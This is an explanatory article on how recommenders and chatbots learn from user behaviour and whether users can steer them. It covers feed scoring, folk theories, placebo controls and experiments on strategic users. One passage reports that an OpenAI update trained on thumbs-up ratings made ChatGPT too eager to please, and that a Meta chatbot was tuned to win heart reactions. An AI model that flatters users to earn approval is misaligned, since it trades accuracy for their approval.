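# Can users steer deployed learning systems through their own behaviour?

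## How recommenders and chatbots learn from what users do

A recommender chooses and orders content for each user, based on predictions it has learned from behaviour. Recommenders fill the video feeds on TikTok and Facebook, pick the next song in a music app and arrange the front page of an online shop. They keep learning after release, using what each person watches, skips, likes or reports to choose what that person and others see later. Chatbots have begun to learn in similar ways from their users' ratings and conversations. In this cycle, which engineers call a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape users' behaviour, which then becomes data for its next outputs.

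Users influence the system through the loop whether or not they mean to. Someone who skips every football clip for a week may want football gone from the feed or may just be tired, but the system records the same skips either way. The effect of skipping on purpose, alone or as a group, depends on what the system does with the skips it records.

### One pass through a feed

The social network X has published code for its "For You" feed, most recently in May 2026. When a user opens the app, the system fetches a record of what the user recently liked, replied to and shared, and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two places. One is a store of recent posts by followed accounts. To find posts by other accounts, a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers (an embedding), turns each post into another, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match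 the user's most closely. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Next comes scoring. For each remaining post, a neural network predicts fifteen probabilities, among them the chance that this user will like it, reply, linger over it, press "not interested", block its author or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

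score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The system gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts for 1 and a report for −50. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a report would score (0.10 × 1) − (0.001 × 50) = 0.05, so the small chance of a report would halve its score. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and shows the top of the list.

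Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description of Facebook's short-video feed, lists much the same stages. A lightweight model narrows the available videos to roughly 10 to 100 before other models make detailed predictions. Some newer feeds drop these stages. OneRec, built by the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, uses one model to generate a whole list of recommendations at once, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test by Kuaishou's engineers in feeds with 400 million daily users, where video views rose by about two per cent over the older system. The newer design still depends on users' reactions, and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) notes that OneRec's successor takes its training rewards directly from user feedback.

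### What the system records, and why watching is weak evidence

The system logs how the user reacts to the posts on the screen. An implicit signal is behaviour, such as watch time or skipping, that the system uses as evidence of a preference the user did not state. An explicit signal is an action the user means as feedback, such as a like, a rating or pressing "Not Interested". Implicit signals are much more common because every video produces one, while most people seldom press a button.

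They are also harder to interpret. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes a person who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. People finish videos because they enjoy them, are frightened, or want to check a claim, and watch time alone does not reliably separate these motives. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) points out that people also choose items partly for their position on the screen and partly for their popularity, which the recommender may itself have produced.

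To test its inferences about users' interests, Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of Facebook videos how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules marked a video as a true interest, the viewer agreed 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2 per cent, so more than a third of its positive judgements were still wrong. These figures come from one company, and a survey answer is only a quick opinion, but Meta's staff have the best access to the data.

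Button presses are a clearer signal of what users want, but they can still mislead. Meta has found cases in which users like a post and then ask to see less of the same. A like may be a courtesy to a friend. Steering a feed is hard in practice because the system also learns from what users pay attention to, even if they don't want more of it. Someone who stops to watch an infuriating video can lead the system to show more like it.

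### Other people's behaviour

Recommenders can infer little from a new user's first ten reactions alone, so they also use collaborative filtering, which infers one person's taste from the behaviour of similar people. If many people who watch boat-building videos also watch woodworking videos, the recommender will probably show some woodworking to a newcomer who has finished two boat-building videos, even if they have never shown an interest in it.

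In a simple mathematical version given by Boutilier and colleagues, the recommender represents each user *u* and each item *i* as a list of numbers of the same length. It estimates the user's affinity for the item by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives the dot product *u · i*. Training adjusts the entries until these estimates fit the behaviour in the log, so people with similar histories end up with similar lists. What the system infers from a user's skip therefore depends partly on which other behaviours have accompanied other people's skips. On Facebook Reels, even the prediction of how long one person will watch a video draws on how many others have watched it to the end, as Meta explains, and one user can't change that input much by behaving carefully.

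Recommenders also explore, which means they show items that their current estimates do not rank best in order to learn from the reaction. The person who receives such an item bears the risk of a worse recommendation, while Boutilier and colleagues observe that much of the benefit may go to other users whose tastes the system can now estimate better. An unwanted video may therefore be a trial rather than a sign that the system has ignored a signal. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Vombatkere and colleagues that traced only about 30 to 50 per cent of TikTok videos to the user's interests and interactions, which leaves a large part of the feed outside that user's influence.

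### The user profile and the shared model

A user's reaction can change the user profile or the shared model. The user profile is what the system has inferred about one person and uses to personalise what that person sees. The shared model is the set of parameters learned from all users' data, which affect what everyone sees. Success at steering one's own feed is no evidence of success at steering the system for everybody, or vice versa.

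The profile can respond quickly. In X's design, it consists mostly of the user's recent history, which the network processes again at each request, so a new like can change the next batch of posts without any change to the network's parameters. Other systems take hours to reflect new activity. Changing the parameters requires training, and the timing of that varies considerably.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system built by engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system logs each click or like, pairs it with data about the request that produced it, and turns the pair into a training example. It can train in batches, working through stored examples, or online, learning from examples as they arrive and sending the changed parameters to the live servers every few minutes.

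The frequent updates include only the embeddings of users and items involved in recent events. The dense weights, which process everyone's data, change more slowly and are deployed less often. So retraining can be almost continuous, and a user's own representation may shift within minutes, while the dense weights change gradually with the behaviour of the whole population. A video's embedding is also shared, so one viewer's reaction adjusts it for all later viewers, though usually by very little.

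### A toy example

The arithmetic below is invented and far simpler than any real recommender, but it shows why the two targets differ so much. Let *p* be the system's estimate of one user's interest in football, between 0 and 1. After each football clip the system updates the estimate:

new *p* = *p* + 0.1 × (*s* − *p*)

Here *s* is 1 if the user watched the clip and 0 if the user skipped it. Each event moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards *s*. The estimate starts at 0.5, and the user skips ten clips in a row, then watches five.

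| Events so far | Estimated interest *p* |
|--|--|
| None | 0.50 |
| 1 skip | 0.45 |
| 5 skips | 0.30 |
| 10 skips | 0.17 |
| 10 skips, then 1 watch | 0.26 |
| 10 skips, then 3 watches | 0.40 |
| 10 skips, then 5 watches | 0.51 |

Five watches undo ten skips because each update is proportional to the gap between the current estimate and the value it is moving towards. By the tenth skip the estimate is already low and falls by only 0.02, whereas the first watch afterwards raises it by 0.08. A rule that adapts quickly to a change of mind also quickly discounts earlier behaviour, and it responds the same way to a lapse as to a change of mind.

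Now suppose that the shared model is just the average of *p* over a million users. The ten skips that took this user from 0.50 to 0.17 lower the average by about 0.0000003. Some 30,000 people would have to skip as this one did to lower it by 0.01. Real shared models are not plain averages, and one person's reactions count for more where there are few others, for example on an obscure video. But Liu and colleagues leave users and items that appear only a handful of times out of their tables, because such rare entries contribute little to the model's quality.

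### How chatbots learn

Chatbots have the same two targets, with memory serving as the user profile. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that summarizes a person's past ChatGPT conversations for use in later ones. If a user mentions being vegetarian while asking about a trip, a request for recipes weeks later should bring vegetarian ones. The user doesn't have to rate anything or ask ChatGPT to remember, and the underlying language model stays the same for everyone else.

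Changing that underlying model takes training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

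Because few people rate anything, developers need ways to learn more from the ratings they have. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can leave on a reply. (They class these as implicit feedback, but hearts are explicit under the definitions above.) Only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages received one. The team trained a second model on a million examples to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart, then used its predictions to train the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them than the version that gave them none. The hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI. Through the second model, the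 habits of a small and untypical group of raters could shape replies to people who had never left a heart.

Chatbots can also learn from users without ratings. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses to its programming agent into rewards, which it uses to adjust the weights that all its users share. Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

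Many people never open the settings that determine whether developers train on their conversations. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large American developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if they rate a reply, the company may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic asks consumers whether it may train on their chats. When they rate a reply, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

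Recommenders are also starting to learn from chatbot conversations. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, in most regions, it would use people's conversations with its AI to help choose the posts, videos and advertisements they see. Someone who asks the chatbot about hiking may then see hiking groups in their feed.

### What would count as successful steering

If a user presses "Not Interested" on ten football clips and sees less football the following month, the button may have worked, or the football season may have ended. Behaviour counts as successful steering only if it produces a lasting change in the intended direction, measured against a comparison account.

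A comparison account helps control for outside changes, such as the end of a season. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run accounts with scripted behaviour and record what each one receives. Mosnar and colleagues ran theirs in pairs on TikTok, with one account as a control and the other differing in a single respect, such as how long it watched certain videos. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The team also ran pairs that behaved identically, because even these accounts receive different videos. A difference between the test and control accounts is evidence that the behaviour had an effect only if it is larger than this background noise. The team also found that switching to another metric could produce completely different findings.

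A test of whether users can steer a system needs to state in advance what change the user wants. A user who skips diet videos and starts to receive extreme workout videos has changed the feed, but whether the change is a success depends on what the user wanted.

A real effect can also be short-lived, as in the toy example, where it vanishes in five clips. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found the same pattern on TikTok, where skipping and "Not Interested" both reduced a topic, but the topic returned for some accounts once they began to watch it again. There is no agreed minimum duration, but a reasonable standard is that the change should continue after the user stops signalling and survive ordinary use, including the occasional lapse. Trattner asks for a similar test of the topic settings that platforms now offer, to check whether an excluded topic comes back before the date the user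 chose.

A comparison account can't show whether users have changed the shared model, because both accounts run on the same parameters. The right test compares two versions of the model, one trained with the behaviour in question and one without, each serving a random share of users. Han and colleagues could run this test because they worked at Meta. Users usually have no second version to compare.

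## What users believe about the algorithm, and how often they are right

Most people who want less football in a feed have no control account to compare with, so they act on a guess about how the algorithm works, which researchers call a folk theory. One person may think that liking a friend's posts brings more of them, and another that the "Not Interested" button does nothing. Someone with a wrong theory can spend weeks on behaviour that has no effect.

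Researchers have collected users' theories about the algorithm since the mid-2010s, mostly through interviews. They have seldom been able to tell how many are correct, because the companies disclose too little for outsiders to check.

### Noticing that there is a filter

Early on, many people did not know that an algorithm was selecting what they saw. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports that 25 of 40 Facebook users interviewed in and around Champaign, Illinois, did not know that Facebook left out some of their friends' posts. When these users missed a post, they assumed that they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

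The team then used a tool called FeedVis to show each participant everything their friends had posted, next to what had appeared in the feed. Some participants had blamed their friends for missing posts that Facebook's filter had hidden. Seven had believed that certain friends never posted, and others had decided that a friend was keeping posts from them because the two weren't close.

The 15 participants who knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven (some of them the same people) had reasoned that nobody could read everything on Facebook. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news. Everyone who ran a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook shows page owners how many people each post reaches. The six participants who had never touched a feed setting were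 all unaware. Using the settings may make people aware of the filter, but people who already suspect a filter also have a reason to look for settings. Years of membership made no noticeable difference, so people seem to learn little about the filter from long exposure to a filtered feed.

Of the 30 participants who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 21 said they had begun to manipulate what they saw. Some had become more selective with their likes, while others liked more posts so that they would keep seeing a friend's updates. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues went on to describe ten folk theories that 40 Facebook users held and based plans on. Participants formed theories quickly when the interface included "seams", visible hints about what the system is doing.

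By 2020, perhaps fewer users were unaware that an algorithm filtered what they saw. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, interviewed 18 viewers aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, none with training in computing. The viewers generally knew that YouTube's recommender existed but had a limited understanding of it. They thought that their own past actions, other users, the algorithm and the company's policies all shaped what they saw. Alvarado and colleagues also describe earlier work by DeVito and colleagues on Twitter users' resistance to a new filtering algorithm.

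In a larger survey for *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. They then used two further surveys of about 1,500 people each to group the metaphors into underlying theories. Such metaphors can reveal users' attitudes, but there is no way to mark them right or wrong.

### Where the theories come from

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) asked 28 people aged 19 to 25 how Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decided who would see their posts. Participants arranged cards showing the factors they believed mattered, then received more cards and could revise the arrangement. About 89 per cent had drawn on their experience of the platform, and half had combined this with outside sources such as friends and magazines.

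Much of that experience was informal trial and error. One participant's brother liked pictures of cats but also saw wrestling in his Instagram feed, which the participant attributed to a single old like on a post with a wrestler in it. An exchange student with most of their friends in Singapore concluded that location was not a factor because posts by people nearby got no priority, though a small weight for location would have produced much the same result. Another participant inferred that content must matter to the ranking because Facebook offered a button for hiding certain content.

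Tips from other people often confirmed a hunch. One participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the feed, and became sure when their boyfriend, who had read it in a Reddit post, said so. Participants who relied only on other people's advice all had below-average web skills, and those who relied only on the platform all had above-average skills, but both groups were small and the whole sample was 28 people.

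Platforms also publish explanations, and some participants had read the help pages. As Alvarado and colleagues note, YouTube has said that it considers watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and what similar people watch. It has not said how it combines these signals, so a user can learn that a signal counts but not whether it counts enough to be worth trying to influence.

People revise their theories when something surprises them, for example when a close friend mentions a post that never appeared in their feed. DeVito and colleagues judged about 61 per cent of their participants' theories to be malleable and 29 per cent rigid. One participant tripled the number of factors in their model when researchers introduced new cards, while another rejected every new card and trusted their own observations. An interview may exaggerate this flexibility, because accepting a researcher's card has no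 consequences for the participant. People with rigid theories tended to have built them from their own use of the platform, with little outside influence.

A correct theory of the algorithm can become outdated when the platform changes. DeVito (2021) examines how people adapt when platforms keep changing and give few cues that they have. A user who notices nothing unexpected may continue a habit that stopped working months ago.

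### Beliefs about skips and buttons

More recent studies ask about the signals that users send on purpose. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 people in China, most of them aged 18 to 25. Nearly all used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, or Xiaohongshu, an app for sharing pictures and videos. The team found that users often turn implicit signals into deliberate ones, for example by skipping a video quickly so that the system will notice. These were the main ways in which participants said they tried to shape their feeds:

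| Action | Participants who mentioned it (of 34) |
|--|--|
| Marking a post "Not interested" | 21 |
| Ignoring or swiping past a post | 20 |
| Starting a new search | 19 |
| Clicking on a post | 14 |
| Leaving the app for a while or switching to another | 12 |
| Lingering on a post | 4 |
| Liking a post | 2 |

The numbers are counts of people who brought up an action in conversation, so they reflect which actions users think of and may miss others they take.

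The participants acted on theories about the algorithm. One woman thought the platform was testing her by reducing a topic slightly to see whether she noticed, so she believed she had to keep pressing the button. Another feared that many presses would keep a post from people who needed it, so she swiped past instead. In a system like X's, presses do push the shared model in that direction, but one person's press usually has very little effect, and a swipe is also a signal. A third participant tried new searches after losing interest in an anime series, but the app kept filling the feed with it.

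Users in an American study, *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026), were gloomier. The team held seven workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. Participants could not connect what they did with what the feed then showed them and how it made them feel, a difficulty the team calls "entanglement".

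Entanglement took several forms. Some participants wanted to reset a feed but found no control for it. Others found several controls and had to guess which to use. One of them, for example, blocked whole accounts to escape a topic. Many complained that the platform treats watching in anger the same as watching with pleasure. Almost every participant said that the features for showing disinterest did not work.

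The complaint about watching is close to the truth, but the belief that the buttons do nothing is more doubtful, since "Not Interested" did reduce a topic in tests on TikTok. If a topic falls from ten videos in a hundred to five, a regular user will still see it every day and may well conclude that the button is broken, because someone with only one account can't easily tell a weak effect from no effect.

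### Predictions that researchers could check

Researchers can measure how often people are right only if they know how the algorithm works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, set up 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from X and assigned each of 1,250 Americans to one of them. Participants first studied a feed ordered from the algorithm's highest-ranked posts to its lowest. They then practised guessing which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, and were told whether they were right. In the final test they judged new pairs without feedback, where random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

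The team expected people to succeed only if an algorithm was available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes easily to mind. People readily think of the number of likes, for example, but not the number of commas. It is compact if people can hold it as a single idea, which rules out a ranking by likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views. It is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. A model that scores posts for how "caring" they are is not aligned if it often scores them wrongly.

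Participants predicted correctly 85 per cent of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54 per cent of the time for the other twenty. Accuracy was 79.6 per cent for the hardest of the five and 61.6 per cent for the easiest of the twenty. Meeting only one or two conditions made no reliable difference. Technical complexity was not the obstacle, because participants could predict a ranking based on a large language model's scores for writing quality, but did much worse with one based on a simple count of words like "I" and "we".

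Only 133 of the 1,250 people ended with a theory that largely or completely matched their algorithm's real rule, and 125 of these had one of the five easy algorithms. The most common mistake was to believe that engagement mattered. Of the people whose algorithm did not use likes, replies or views, 44 per cent thought that it did. Counts of likes, replies and views appear on every post, so they come to mind first.

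Real feeds look hard to predict by these standards. X's fifteen weighted probabilities are not a compact idea, and the screen doesn't show how long a user lingers. Popowski and colleagues expect many commercial feeds to be hard to predict for such reasons, but they tested no personalised feeds and gave people a single session with an algorithm that never changed. A personalised feed might be easier to predict in one respect, if "it picks what I like" is roughly correct. The 54 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often TikTok or Facebook users are right. The experiment also asked people to predict how a system ranks posts, whereas a user who wants to steer a system has to predict how it will respond to their own behaviour.

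### When a false theory is good enough

A user's theory about an algorithm can be useful even if it is wrong. DeVito and colleagues describe a student from India who wanted to share their photographs of America with friends at home. The student noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags and concluded that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post. After starting to use them, the student reported more attention from the intended audience, though hashtags may not have been the main cause.

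In the prediction experiment too, about 8 per cent of participants scored 80 per cent or more with a theory that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. One woman expected the shorter post to rank first and was right 87 per cent of the time, although the algorithm she was predicting used likes, retweets and views. For the posts the team used in the ranking by likes, ranking by replies would have put every pair in the same order.

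To steer a feed, a user needs more than a theory that predicts it well. Suppose a feed ranks a friend's posts by how often the user has liked that friend's earlier posts, but the user believes it ranks them by replies. As long as the user likes and replies to the same people, the theory will predict the feed well, because the friends who get replies also get likes. If the user then starts replying to a neglected friend without liking anything, that friend's posts will stay where they are.

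A theory is also more useful if users can act on it. According to the notes in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017), Karrie Karahalios, who worked on the Facebook studies, said in a talk that only two of the theories were useful, because those two let users act. Some Twitter users believed that the algorithm would show whatever the company wanted them to see. Popowski and colleagues point out that such a theory can make sense of a feed afterwards but is a poor basis for prediction. The people in Milton's workshops who thought that companies deliberately exploit their attention may be right about the motive, but believing this doesn't help them decide what to do.

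Vague theories are also hard to correct. More than fifty people in the prediction experiment responded to wrong guesses by adding factors to their theories. They often ended up with a list, such as views, retweets, date and politics, without saying how the factors combined. Some mixture of them could explain almost any result, which Popowski and colleagues suspect leads to overconfidence.

A user can test a belief about which action matters. Someone who thinks that lingering on cooking videos brings more of them can scroll past them quickly for two weeks, keep everything else the same and count how many appear. Comparing the results with a second account on which the user still lingers would make the test stronger. A large effect should be visible despite random variation in the feed.

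### Beliefs about suppression

Users also hold beliefs about how a platform treats whole groups of people. Karizat and colleagues (2021) studied TikTok users who believed that the system suppresses marginalised social identities. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, these users changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to align their own feeds with their identities and partly to influence what other people saw. Li and colleagues also cite studies of users who turned to coded language, or opened new accounts after what they took to be a "shadowban", in which a platform reduces an account's reach without telling its owner.

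Users who believe an algorithm suppresses their posts because of their identity cannot tell from their own accounts alone whether they are right. They can see that a post reached few people, but the audience may have been uninterested, the hour may have been bad, or the system may have tested the post on the wrong viewers. To find out, they would need to know how the same post would have done if someone with a different identity had posted it.

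Random variation in reach makes suppression even harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts reach 1,000 people on average, with a standard deviation also of 1,000, and that a platform cuts one group's reach by a fifth. An investigator would need about 200 posts from that group and 200 comparable posts from others before the expected gap of 200 people was twice its standard error. A busy creator might have 200 posts but would lack the comparable ones. Creators pool their experience, in what researchers call algorithmic gossip, but those who feel suppressed are more likely to speak up.

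The suspicion could still be true. A platform could cut a group's reach deliberately, or a model could learn to do so from other users' reactions. Investigators can test for this with many matched accounts or with the platform's own records. FeedVis shows why access to data matters. Facebook users could not see what the filter had removed until researchers collected their friends' posts and set them beside the filtered feed.

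### When an explanation unsettles a correct belief

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that when users misunderstand an algorithm, explaining more can backfire. They built a tool that reads a person's account of an emotional experience and moves a needle to show how positive or negative the writing is, which it calculates by adding up weights for individual words. One version showed only the needle, while the other also coloured each word by its weight, which revealed nearly everything about the method.

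Twelve students tried the tool in a first study. Several were confused when they saw only the needle, and the coloured words helped them understand the tool. But one student had already worked out, roughly correctly, that the tool weighed positive words against negative ones, and began to doubt this after seeing the colours. The paper's title quotes what the student said at that point.

In the second study, 41 people each used the tool either with coloured words or without them. When the needle's reading differed sharply from people's own view of their writing, those who saw coloured words thought the tool more accurate than those who didn't. When the reading matched the writer's view, the colours made the tool seem less accurate. They exposed small errors that the overall reading had hidden, such as counting "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled".

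These results are mostly about confidence in the tool, and only the one student clearly lost confidence in a correct theory. The studies were also small, and findings about an emotion meter may not apply to a feed. Still, a recommender's explanations could have the same effect, because even a system that is usually right makes many odd individual choices. A user who has correctly noticed that skipping videos on a topic makes it appear less often might stop believing this after reading a strange explanation for one video.

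### Controls that do nothing

Users may not notice whether a control works. In an interview study and an online study, *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) gave some users of an experimental social media feed settings that worked and others settings that produced random results. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked, so the settings acted as placebos.

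When the feed did not do what they expected, users often blamed themselves, even when the setting was random. This makes a broken control harder to discover, because people who think they have used it wrongly will try again instead of doubting the control.

Other changes can alter the feeling of control without giving users more influence over recommendations. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) reports that small changes to the design of TikTok's feed affect people's sense of agency, and that participants liked a version divided into pages best. Pages may help people stop scrolling, but they don't by themselves change how the recommender responds to a skip. The Facebook users in the 2015 study also felt more in control after learning about the filter, although Facebook had changed nothing for them. Some had started using the settings, so part of that feeling may have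 been justified.

Users' sense of control is therefore not a measure of their actual control, since they can overestimate or underestimate it. Vaccaro's participants were pleased with settings that did nothing, while Milton's dismissed buttons that have some effect, at least on TikTok. If a platform adds a "show me less" button and users are happier, that doesn't show that the button works. To test it, the platform would need to give some users a dummy button and check whether the real one removes more of what users asked not to see.

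## Whether people change their behaviour to shape what they are shown

A person who believes that a feed responds to skips may start skipping videos they would have enjoyed. This is strategic behaviour, which means departing from what one wants in the moment to change what the system does later. Experiments and surveys suggest that many ordinary users do this. Recommender designers usually assume that they don't, and treat each skip as reflecting only the user's opinion of that video. Boutilier and colleagues at Google expected users to be less strategic than content creators.

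### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe two kinds of user. Let *Z* be the item the system recommends, *B* the user's response and *U(Z, B)* the payoff the user gets from responding that way. A naive user always picks the response with the highest immediate payoff:

choose *B* to maximise *U(Z, B)*

A strategic user looks ahead over *T* recommendations. This user picks a policy, a rule for how to respond to each item, with the highest expected total:

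choose the policy that maximises the expected value of *U(Z₁, B₁)* + *U(Z₂, B₂)* + … + *U(Z_T, B_T)*

The two users differ because a user's response to one item affects which items they see later. The user predicts this effect from a belief about how the algorithm works, which may be a mistaken folk theory. If *T* is 1, the two users behave alike because there is no later item to influence.

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but expects that watching it will fill the feed with cats. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that watching the cat video is worth 5 and skipping it is worth 0. If the user watches it, the next nine videos will all be cat videos, worth 1 each. If the user skips it, the next nine will be a mixture, worth 3 each.

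| Response | Payoff now | Next nine videos | Total |
|--|--|--|--|
| Watch | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Skip | 0 | 27 | 27 |

The naive user watches the cat video, while the strategic user skips it. The strategic choice depends on how long the user expects to stay, because if they planned to close the app after one more video, watching would yield 6 and skipping 3. It also depends on what the user believes about the algorithm. Someone who thinks that only likes count would expect to get 5 + 27 = 32 by watching the cat video without liking it.

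A naive user's behaviour does not depend on their time horizon or their beliefs about the system. Researchers can therefore detect strategic behaviour without knowing what users like, by changing users' beliefs or horizons at random and seeing whether their behaviour changes too.

### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme values. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random from a bank of 196, whatever the listener did.

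The team varied two things, one of which was the incentive condition. Half the participants read that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, which gave them a reason to consider how their choices would affect those recommendations. The other half read that the study was about what the general population likes.

Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another read that it would give more weight to dwell time, meaning how long they stayed on each song. A third group was told only to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify.

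The information changed how often people used the buttons. Participants in the "likes" group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 in the "dwell" group. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, although these averages put it nearer 1.8.) The third group fell between them, with about three fewer likes and dislikes than the "likes" group and about three more than the "dwell" group.

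The evidence on dwell time was weaker. A listener trying to influence recommendations through dwell time would stay longer on songs they like and leave songs they dislike sooner, which would make listening times more varied without necessarily changing the average. Listening times varied more in the "dwell" group and less in the "likes" group, but neither difference was statistically significant after the team corrected for testing many outcomes. The average time did not change significantly either.

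The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour. Participants who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on other controls, such as pause and restart. They also spent about 18 per cent less time on each song. They seem to have gone through songs quickly to give the player more feedback, even though this meant hearing less of the music they might have enjoyed.

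If people respond to information about the algorithm because they want better recommendations, the information should matter more to those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which fits the model badly. They suggest that people brought habits from services such as Spotify, including a belief that likes count for more than dwell time. Habit could also explain why participants who did not expect recommendations still changed how they used the buttons.

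Independent evidence for such habits comes from *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five studies using the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. According to Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), where the team worked, participants who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. They continued after learning that the training had ended, when a purely strategic player would have stopped. Kool says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the researchers did not ask about motives, and that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

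### Were participants just doing what the experimenters wanted?

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A participant who reads that likes matter could press the like button more often just to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues give three arguments against this explanation.

Their best argument comes from the incentive condition. Each participant read only one description of the study, so they could not easily guess what was being compared. The description did not mention any button, yet all five of the team's main measures of behaviour changed, including button clicks. People who expected recommendations may simply have paid more attention to the task. But the expectation of recommendations led frequent users of music services to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for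 infrequent users, as one would expect if people were trying to get recommendations they valued.

The second argument is that the "dwell" group used likes and dislikes less, although its instructions did not mention them. This is less convincing, because participants who wanted to please the researchers could infer that an algorithm based on listening time gives less weight to likes and dislikes.

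The third concerns age. When they expected recommendations, participants under 35 made 5.6 extra fast skips and older participants made 1.3, while the older group appeared to rely more on the other controls. The team argues that a wish to please the researchers would not lead the two groups to use such different methods. However, it might do so if younger people have a different idea of what a researcher wants, and the difference in the use of other controls was not statistically significant.

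Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain everything, though they may have inflated the effect of the information. The experiment also can't separate honest signals from misleading ones, because the researchers didn't know which songs each person enjoyed. Pressing "like" takes almost no effort, so a listener who presses it on a song they enjoy to get more of the same counts as strategic in this model, as does one who presses it on a song they dislike to get more of its genre.

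Participants could not steer the player during the sessions, because the team deliberately had it play songs at random. If the player had responded to them, people who behaved differently would have heard different songs, and the team could not have told whether the instructions or the songs had changed their behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that people try to shape what a recommender learns, but it did not test whether they succeed.

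### What people say they do on real platforms

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47 per cent described doing so, 28 per cent did not and 25 per cent gave unclear answers. The 47 per cent is a rough average from ten separate sessions in which the team had ChatGPT sort the answers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree.

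The written answers are more informative than the percentage. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but marked it as liked, hoping to get more punk. Others left a playlist running for a day or two to push recommendations towards a genre. Some opened a friend's link in a private browser window or on a spare YouTube account so that it would not affect their profile. One played videos they disliked in an empty room so that YouTube would not "pigeonhole" them.

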